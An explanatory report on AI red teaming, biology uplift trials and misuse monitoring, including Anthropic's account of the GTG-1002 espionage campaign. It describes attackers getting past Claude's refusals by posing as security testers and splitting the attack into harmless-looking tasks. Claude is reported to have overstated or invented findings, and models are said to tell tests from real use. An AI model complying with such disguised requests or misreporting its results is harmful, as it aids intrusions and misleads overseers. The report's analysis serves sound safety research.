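# Red teaming for early warning of AI misuse, and independent testing of AI risk

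## Red teaming, misuse monitoring and independent testing explained

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful capabilities or weak protections in a system. AI companies do it mostly before they release a model, to learn what a hostile user could get it to do. Much of what they look for is misuse, which is when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write letters in a bank's name. Harm that a system causes against its users' wishes is a separate problem and needs other tests.

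One proposal would turn red teaming from a check before release into an ongoing source of early warning about misuse of deployed systems. Another would have outsiders do the red teaming, because they have less reason than the developer to play down risks. Judging either proposal requires knowing what a red team can and cannot find out.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using independent evaluators who attacked classified systems to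 find their weak points. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military and the CIA set up units to challenge their own colleagues' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI has inherited the practice of attacking systems but neglected that of challenging assumptions, with red teams probing a finished model and seldom asking whether the plan behind it was sound.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used outside experts as red teamers since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The company first identifies the open questions about the model and the kind of adversary the testers should imagine, and chooses testers to match. Then it decides which version of the model to give them. An early version shows what the model can do without safeguards,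 which are measures that stop or deter misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. The version that customers use shows whether the safeguards work, but customers already have access to it by then. The testers write prompts, try to "jailbreak" the model (get it to do what its safeguards forbid), and record what happens.

Red teaming gives the company a file of cases, each with the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the tester's reasons for it. Staff compare the cases with company policy and turn some of them into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to expand the red teamers' prompts into a larger set, then used that set to check that the system refused or rewrote forbidden requests. The file goes out of date because companies keep changing models after release, as Ahmad and colleagues admit.

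### Three questions about malicious use

A case file records what a determined tester got out of a model, but it doesn't show whether a criminal would make the same effort. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) breaks the likelihood of misuse into three questions: whether the system can do the harmful thing at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it for that purpose in practice (observed use). The framework reduces uncertainty only about misuses that somebody has already identified, such as phishing emails, which trick the recipient into giving away a password or money.

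One success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. Testers identify the skills the task needs, such as imitating a bank's tone or inventing a pretext, decide what would count as success, and try to get the model to do it. A near miss may also be enough. If the model refuses to write a phishing email but produces a flawless payment reminder from an invented supplier, phishing is plausible. Red teaming is the usual method at this stage. It is fairly quick, developers can do it before public release, and AI models can increasingly generate some of the attacks.

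Its main weakness is what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. A model may fail at a task because the tester did not find the right way to draw out its ability. They cite an experiment in which adding the words "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. A better prompt, an extra tool or a second try might succeed where the first attempt failed, and nobody knows when the team has tried enough. Testers can gain some confidence by training the model further on the harmful task, which is called fine-tuning. If it still cannot do the task, it probably could not do it before. But fine-tuning could also produce a dangerous model, which the testers would have to keep from getting out.

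The central quantity is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI system than with other available means, such as the internet. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate its importance with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result impressed policymakers, but the exercise had not tested whether the students would have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that did measure uplift found more mixed results.

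Researchers can measure a model's performance with benchmarks or experiments. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are cheap and repeatable, but the model may have been trained on the answers. Experiments are more realistic. For example, many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and a researcher could have the model write some of them and compare how many people click. The model's value to a criminal also depends on how many of its drafts are usable and whether using it makes detection more likely. Researchers cannot ethically give a new model to a real gang to see how the gang does with it, and the gang may in any case use a version without safeguards.

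The last question is what people actually do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. Developers can answer part of it through misuse monitoring, which means examining live use of their systems to find malicious accounts. An espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 shows how this works. Developers can't see how people use a model that anyone can download and run, so the work falls to journalists, investigators who use public sources and people who keep databases of incidents.

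Observing how people use a technology corrects experts' guesses about how it will be misused. In the 1980s, US analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Goldstein and Sastry note that criminals instead used encryption to hide. But observers see only the misuse they catch, and criminals who avoid detection may behave differently from those who don't. A phishing email also looks much like an ordinary business letter unless the observer knows who receives it. And past misuse doesn't show for certain what criminals will do next year with a better model.

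Ordinary red teaming answers only the first of these questions. For phishing the answer has long been yes, since any model that writes decent business letters can write a deceitful one, so a warning based on plausibility alone would apply to every release. The warning becomes informative when it also covers how much the model improves on what criminals already have and whether they have started to use it. Findings on those later questions also have to reach red teams. Goldstein and Sastry concede that practice is less orderly than their sequence, since observed misuse can prompt red teaming for a harm that nobody had listed, and a performance study can show which variant of an attack deserves another look. Red teams that receive threat intelligence, the security term for information about real adversaries, their aims and their current methods, can imitate what criminals are doing now rather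 than what the team imagines they do.

### What makes a warning early

An early warning is evidence that misuse is coming or has begun, received soon enough for someone to act on it. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the harm. Suppose a red team reports in March that a model due for release in May can write convincing phishing emails in a language that fraudsters have so far handled badly. The developer has at least a month to delay the release, alert banks in the country concerned, or train the model to refuse such requests. If nobody is responsible for taking steps like these, the report is a finding but not a warning. Ahmad and colleagues touch on this gap when they write that red teaming needs externally set thresholds and clear accountability for the risks it uncovers.

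Some warnings are about capability, meaning what a misuser could do with the model. These can come earliest but are the least certain, since the misuser may never appear. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed.

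In a warning about weakened safeguards, the model's capability is already known, and the new information is that the protection against its misuse fails. Red teamers on DALL-E found that they could get past its defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for things that merely look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. After release, safeguards can fail whenever someone posts a new jailbreak, and the lead time is however long criminals take to start using it.

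Monitoring detects misuse that is already under way. It provides the strongest evidence of any kind of warning, but it comes too late for the first victims. The developer can still protect later ones by closing accounts and telling likely targets. Earlier warnings are less certain, so a developer who waits for solid evidence will usually get it only after someone has been harmed.

### Who does the testing

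Goldstein and Sastry outline three ways to organise a red team. The first uses the company's own employees, who know the model and often have the best techniques for eliciting its abilities. But they may lack expertise in particular threats, fall into groupthink or run out of time. If they believe the company wants to release the model, they also have a reason to understate a risk or never look for it.

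In the second, the company hires individual outside contractors, who bring a wider range of expertise, are less likely to share the company's habits of thought, and can warn the public if a release is premature. The danger is that the industry captures them. To protect its secrets, the company will often require a nondisclosure agreement, which may deter a contractor from speaking out when it matters, and it may design the whole exercise to reassure regulators. A field experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat bears on the separate question of whether payment itself biases testers.

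The third form puts an overseer between the company and the testers, such as a government AI safety institute that recruits researchers or arranges their access. This makes the process look more objective. A researcher who tests for three companies needs vetting only once, and the overseer can decide when nondisclosure agreements are acceptable and make sure findings are published when necessary. Goldstein and Sastry see a lack of resources as the risk if the law requires such testing. They also allow for a mix, in which a government runs a few mandatory tests and companies oversee a larger number of less critical ones.

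The terms "third party" and "independent" are used inconsistently in AI testing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, defines them strictly. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation under contract, and third-party evaluation independently of the company. Companies and the press usually call contracted testers "third party" too. Goldstein and Sastry apply the term to the overseer, which in their account could even be the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Ahmad and colleagues list "independent assessment" among the benefits of external red teaming, although OpenAI picks the testers, decides which version of the model they see and generally sets the first priorities.

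This report uses plainer terms to avoid that confusion. An outside tester is anyone who tests a system and is not on the developer's staff. A contracted tester is an outside tester who works under an agreement with the developer. An uncontracted tester is an outside tester with no such agreement, which is what the strict scheme means by a third party. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works temporarily on the developer's premises and in its systems. Redaction is the removal of passages from an outside tester's report at the developer's request.

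A tester is fully independent when the company being tested does not choose it, pay it, or control its methods or what it publishes. A tester can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a government institute may take no money from a company but still need its consent to publish. Testers who have no contract with the company tend to be the most independent but to have the least access, and they mostly have to work with what any customer can see. Longpre and colleagues credit them with breadth, speed and freedom from conflicts of interest.

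### When a red team finds nothing

A red team's failure to break a model's safeguards is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts to get a phishing email past the safeguards and fails every time. If the true success rate were 0.3 percent, about one such exercise in twenty would still end with 1,000 failures, so the result cannot exclude that rate with the customary 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 phishing emails. This calculation assumes that criminals try the same things as testers, and the success rate could be higher if they don't.

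Bengio and colleagues stress that when a red team identifies no risks, that does not mean the risks are low, since flaws often escape detection, especially when the team has little access or few resources. They also report doubts about whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which may keep a dangerous ability hidden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists red teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them.

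An earlier paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), was more critical. It examined six red-teaming exercises on the models of that period, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's first two Claude models. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Paid crowdworkers had less than an hour per task and kept returning to harms that were easy to produce. No standard governed what companies had to publish, and only half of the exercises produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. The paper concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience.

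That phrase is used more widely than the evidence for it justifies. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in all six cases red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. All six models were released, which could mean that the companies ignored what they learned or that they fixed the problems, but too little was published to tell which. The sample is also biased towards released models, because the cases came from public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly drops a model after a bad exercise has little reason to publish a report.

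The public record of testing is still thin, as it was for the models of 2023. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as its example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not repeat the tests behind the safety claims, because key parts of the risk assessment stayed secret and the capability tests relied largely on internal methods. This matters most when testers report finding no problems. Anyone with access to the model can check a reported jailbreak by trying it, but a finding of no problems is only as reliable as the search behind it, which outsiders cannot inspect. Secrecy is not always necessary. For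 one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could reproduce it.

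## OpenAI's biology trial of 2024, designed as an early warning

Before 2024, red teamers had already got GPT-4 to give out information relevant to biological weapons. This showed that misuse was plausible, but much of the information was also on the internet, so it didn't show uplift, meaning that the model helped people do more than they could with the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people that tried to measure uplift directly. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) OpenAI wanted the experiment to serve as a "tripwire", a test it could repeat on new models to signal when caution and further testing were needed.

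### How OpenAI measured uplift

Half of the participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone, making four groups of 25. Because assignment was random, only the model or chance could make the two groups within a cohort differ, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

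The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the standard version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI also taught participants how to use a language model effectively, since unskilled use would make the model look less useful than it is.

Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea for a biological threat to its release. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants answered in writing and did no laboratory work. They had five hours under supervision and typically took about three.

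An outside specialist, who did not know which participants had access to GPT-4, marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it. In the accuracy marking, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a participant who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

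With GPT-4, the experts' mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although some of that may only reflect the length of chatbot answers. The model did not save time or lead to more original answers. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's criterion. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge of biology or from using a model that never refused.

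OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the result was inconclusive. It also noted that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, OpenAI suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to be the main obstacle.

### Why a non-significant result is weak reassurance

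The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A large difference can fail this test, as happened in one of OpenAI's own comparisons. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 or more as a sign of increased concern. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored that high, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

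If GPT-4 made no difference, the same five experts would have reached a score of 8 whatever they used, and random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.17, so the fourfold difference is not statistically significant. With one success in the internet group, the GPT-4 group would have needed six for a p-value just under 0.05.

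OpenAI's criterion was stricter than that because the trial made 50 comparisons, across two cohorts, five tasks and five measures. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 92 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction guards against such false positives by dividing the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so each p-value has to be below 0.001. In the example above, 11 experts with GPT-4 would have had to reach a score of 8, compared with 1 without it.

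Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He wrote that it suits researchers who test many relationships with no prior expectation, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

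Marcus is right that the correction made a real effect harder to see. But critics singled out total accuracy after they knew it gave a significant result. Publicly naming the main measure before collecting any data would avoid this dispute, and Marcus called for a larger study that did so. His argument about the five tasks is weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five, which he compared to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain the better biologists, it would probably lead on every task.

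His broader objection holds with or without the correction. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, especially in a small sample. If the true success rates were 4 and 16 percent, a researcher would need roughly 75 to 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, even with no correction. OpenAI had 25 per group, and acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It had kept the groups small to limit cost, time and the number of people exposed to dangerous information.

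Differences between people make small samples even less informative. In a parallel study by the RAND Corporation, 15 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with chatbots and some without, and RAND found no significant difference between them. Walsh recounts that RAND added a team with long experience of language models partway through the study. That team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, and RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

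The usual significance test also controls the wrong error for an early warning, because a 5 percent threshold limits how often researchers raise a false alarm but not how often they miss a real effect. OpenAI made this point itself and noted that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. It had also not decided how much uplift would be dangerous, so even after a significant result, it would have had to decide whether GPT-4 helped enough to justify delaying a release or adding safeguards.

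### From written answers to laboratory work

If practical skill holds people back more than information does, a written test may exaggerate what a chatbot adds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous exchanges.

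Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The team registered its main measure, completion of the three core tasks, in advance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a chatbot.

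Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no chatbots (6.6 percent). The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with chatbots reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

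The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without chatbots and 40.4 percent with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Chatbot users did better on most other measures. In the task of growing cells, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who reach one step are largely those who reached the step before.

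After the main analysis found no clear effect, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that used evidence from each task to steady the estimates for the others. The model estimated that chatbots raised the success rate on a typical task 1.42 times. If its assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but there may be none. This analysis deserves less weight than a registered one because the team chose it after seeing the results.

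The chatbot users' records suggest why the benefit was small. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Forty percent of these users never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### What the laboratory trial settles about newer models

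Written tests with largely the same models gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without chatbots on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

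The study was smaller than the laboratory trial and only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without chatbots. Still, even the low end of its interval is about as high as the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task. Much of the help a chatbot gives on paper seems to have been lost when novices had to do the laboratory work. The chatbots also often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

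The laboratory trial therefore gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models when used by novices with four hours' training in how to use them. It is a poor guide to later models. Better models and more practised users could avoid the wrong sequences and weak prompting, and Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that reportedly makes far fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Novices' laboratory skills may improve more slowly than chatbots, but the trial does not show how much that would limit the help a better model could give.

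In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. A malicious group, however, might work for longer than eight weeks and with more determination. The trial was also not wholly separate from the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design.

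### What the developers acted on

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter safeguards before this evidence existed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic applied these protections because Opus 4 did so much better in testing than its predecessor that the company could no longer rule out this capability, though it had not confirmed it.

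A small uplift trial was part of that testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 produced a "significantly greater" level of performance than Google search or earlier models. The trial contributed to this warning, but it was a short written exercise with fewer people per group than OpenAI's 2024 trial.

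Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25 percent, which puts the threshold at 125 percent. This is impossible unless scores can exceed 100 percent, and Anthropic had not published the range. Ho and Berg also found it unclear how the company had arrived at the threshold.

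In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this means that a model could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI was investing in laboratory trials with novices, but said it was putting safeguards in place without waiting for the results.

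On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to the card, OpenAI chose the label because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it judged that several improvements, each minor on its own, could together take a model past it.

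This judgement rested partly on several tests that were much cheaper than a laboratory trial, and their results were mixed. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Two virologists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also spent about ten hours red teaming ChatGPT agent, and found that it could handle more of a complex request at once than earlier models could.

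Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. They warned that some of its mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. OpenAI had this assessment before the laboratory trial ended, and it is close to what Hong and colleagues observed in their novices.

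One of the tests of ChatGPT agent used written questions on the same five stages as the 2024 experiment. OpenAI had again designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, but this time the model answered them alone and another AI model marked the answers. A company can run such a test on every new model, as a tripwire requires. But without a comparison group of people using only the internet, the test measures what the model knows rather than uplift.

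The laboratory trial could not have prompted OpenAI's decision, because it began only three weeks before ChatGPT agent came out and its results appeared seven months after the release. In August OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. At both companies the warning came from inexpensive tests and staff judgement, and at Anthropic a small written trial added to the evidence.

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, even though they did not find strong evidence that chatbots enabled amateurs to make biological weapons. They reasoned that a poor score on a biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because the performance may not carry over to a laboratory. By June 2025 models had reached or passed expert level on most public biology benchmarks, so these tests could no longer show that a new model added little risk.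 They were also becoming less useful for distinguishing one new model from the next.

Whether the later trial shows that the safeguards were a false alarm depends on the rule a company adopts. A company that acts only on a significant increase in success would have left them off, while a company that acts unless it can exclude a doubling would have turned them on, because the interval extends to 2.62. The second rule makes more sense when the possible harm is a pandemic. But small trials can rarely exclude a doubling, so in practice this rule would require safeguards for nearly every capable model, and researchers with legitimate questions would meet refusals from each one.

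### Slow trials and fast releases

Almost eight months passed between the first session of the laboratory trial and the publication of its results. The available models also changed during the sessions. Hong and colleagues gave the chatbot group access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the sessions ended. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models and barely covers the newest ones. No participant had used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months after publication.

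A research team can avoid some of that delay by showing developers its findings before publishing them. The eight weeks in the laboratory are harder to shorten, because so few people finished the tasks that a quicker trial would probably have produced even fewer successes to compare. Ho and Berg suggest running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for every model. Many models would then go on sale before anyone had tested them with novices in a laboratory.

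Such a trial can still give warning about later models if it finds a clear effect. If novices do much better with last year's chatbot, they will probably do at least as well with this year's, unless its safeguards are stronger. A finding of no effect can't be extended to later models in this way, because the next one may be good enough to help novices.

Laboratory trials can also show developers how far to trust cheaper written tests. Chatbots from mid-2025 made novices about four times as accurate on written problems and perhaps 1.4 times as successful at a typical laboratory task. These figures come from two studies with different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. If a later pair of studies with newer models found the two figures closer together, high scores on written tests would be a more serious warning than they were in 2025.

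## The espionage campaign Anthropic found in its own traffic in 2025

Unlike trials and written tests, which estimate what someone could do with a model, misuse monitoring can show what people are already doing with it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it observes abusing AI. Anthropic described the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

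### What Anthropic found and what it did

The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its members chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to Claude and collected the results. Claude explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, gathered passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the other tools were ordinary open-source programs for security testing.

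Anthropic trains Claude to refuse work like this. The group got around the refusals by pretending to be security firms testing a client's defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The pretence worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which the warning came too late to prevent. The bans may not have ended the campaign, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first noticed it.

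### How much of the attack the model carried out

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In a shorter announcement the same day, Anthropic wrote that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

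TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's autonomy and played down the human role, and that some suspected marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reported disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. TechRadar still thought it likely that Claude had carried out a large part of the attack, so the dispute is mainly about what the percentage means.

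The percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. The people who picked the targets, built the software and approved each intrusion made most of the choices that determined the harm. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

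Anthropic based its estimate on the number of requests, their speed and the pattern of activity, but did not publish the calculation. Anthropic first wrote in its announcement that there were "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. A person could not type that fast, so the group must have automated its requests. But ordinary network-scanning software also works faster than a person, so the speed does not show how much guidance the model needed.

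The share of the work that Claude did also does not measure uplift. A well-funded state group could have hired more hackers instead, and Anthropic had no comparison group working without Claude.

The November report also lacks technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names and traces of malware, which security teams use to search their own records for an intruder. Without them, an organisation that Anthropic had not contacted could not use the report to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked it. Outside researchers also had little to compare with the known habits of Chinese state groups, so they had to take the attribution on trust.

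Anthropic did not answer these criticisms in the corrected announcement or in its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The newer report includes indicators for many of its cases, though Anthropic does not present them as a response. Outsiders can use them to check who used a particular server, but not what that person asked Claude to do. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the new claims could not be verified either. Some can be partly checked. For example, Microsoft had already reported in July on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group.

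### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Such research can support vaccine development, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's staff investigated because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

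Investigators then group related activity by looking for accounts that share infrastructure, instructions or templates, since one operation may use many accounts. The chikungunya request led them to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In another case, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.

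Investigators then read the accounts' exchanges in context, compare them with public sources and try to work out who is behind the accounts. A request that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious when read with the requests that came before it. This work involves a lot of data, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the records of the GTG-1002 campaign.

If the investigators conclude the use was malicious, the company bans the accounts and adjusts its classifiers to recognise similar behaviour. Bans often work only temporarily. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered under new identities.

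Finally, the company tells others what it has found so that victims can secure their systems, authorities can investigate, and other AI companies can search for the same people among their own users. Anthropic also receives tips. It found a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian one in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. In both cases, outsiders noticed the people involved before Anthropic's own systems had led to an investigation.

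Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy, and classifiers find only the kinds of misuse they were designed to find. Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024 to reduce both problems. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, and the tool discards groups with too few users. Analysts can see that many people are asking for a certain kind of help without reading what any one of them wrote.

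Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did. Clio protects privacy by requiring a minimum group size, so it may miss an operation with only a few accounts. To ban anyone, staff have to trace the group back to individual accounts, which gives up some of that privacy.

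### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious accounts are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that a company has 10 million accounts and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. (These figures are illustrative, since companies do not publish the real ones.)

The classifier then flags 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only 90 of 10,090 flags are right, which is 0.9 percent. In general, the share of flags that are right is

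*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious accounts that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Here *p* is 0.00001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001.

When malicious accounts are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching the last few offenders does. Catching every malicious account would add ten correct flags and raise the share only to 1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would leave about 1,000 false alarms and raise the share to 8 percent.

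Suppose a second check keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and clears 99 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are right. Investigators can examine 181 accounts one by one far more easily than 10,090. But the two checks together have missed 19 of the 100 malicious accounts, and if the company banned every account still flagged, it would still ban more innocent customers than malicious ones.

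This calculation assumes that the second check is good at clearing the accounts the first one wrongly flagged. It may not be, because a genuine security firm asks for many of the things GTG-1002 asked for, and both checks might flag it for the same reason. If the second check cleared only 90 percent of the wrong flags, about 1,000 innocent accounts would remain and only 7 percent of the remaining flags would be right.

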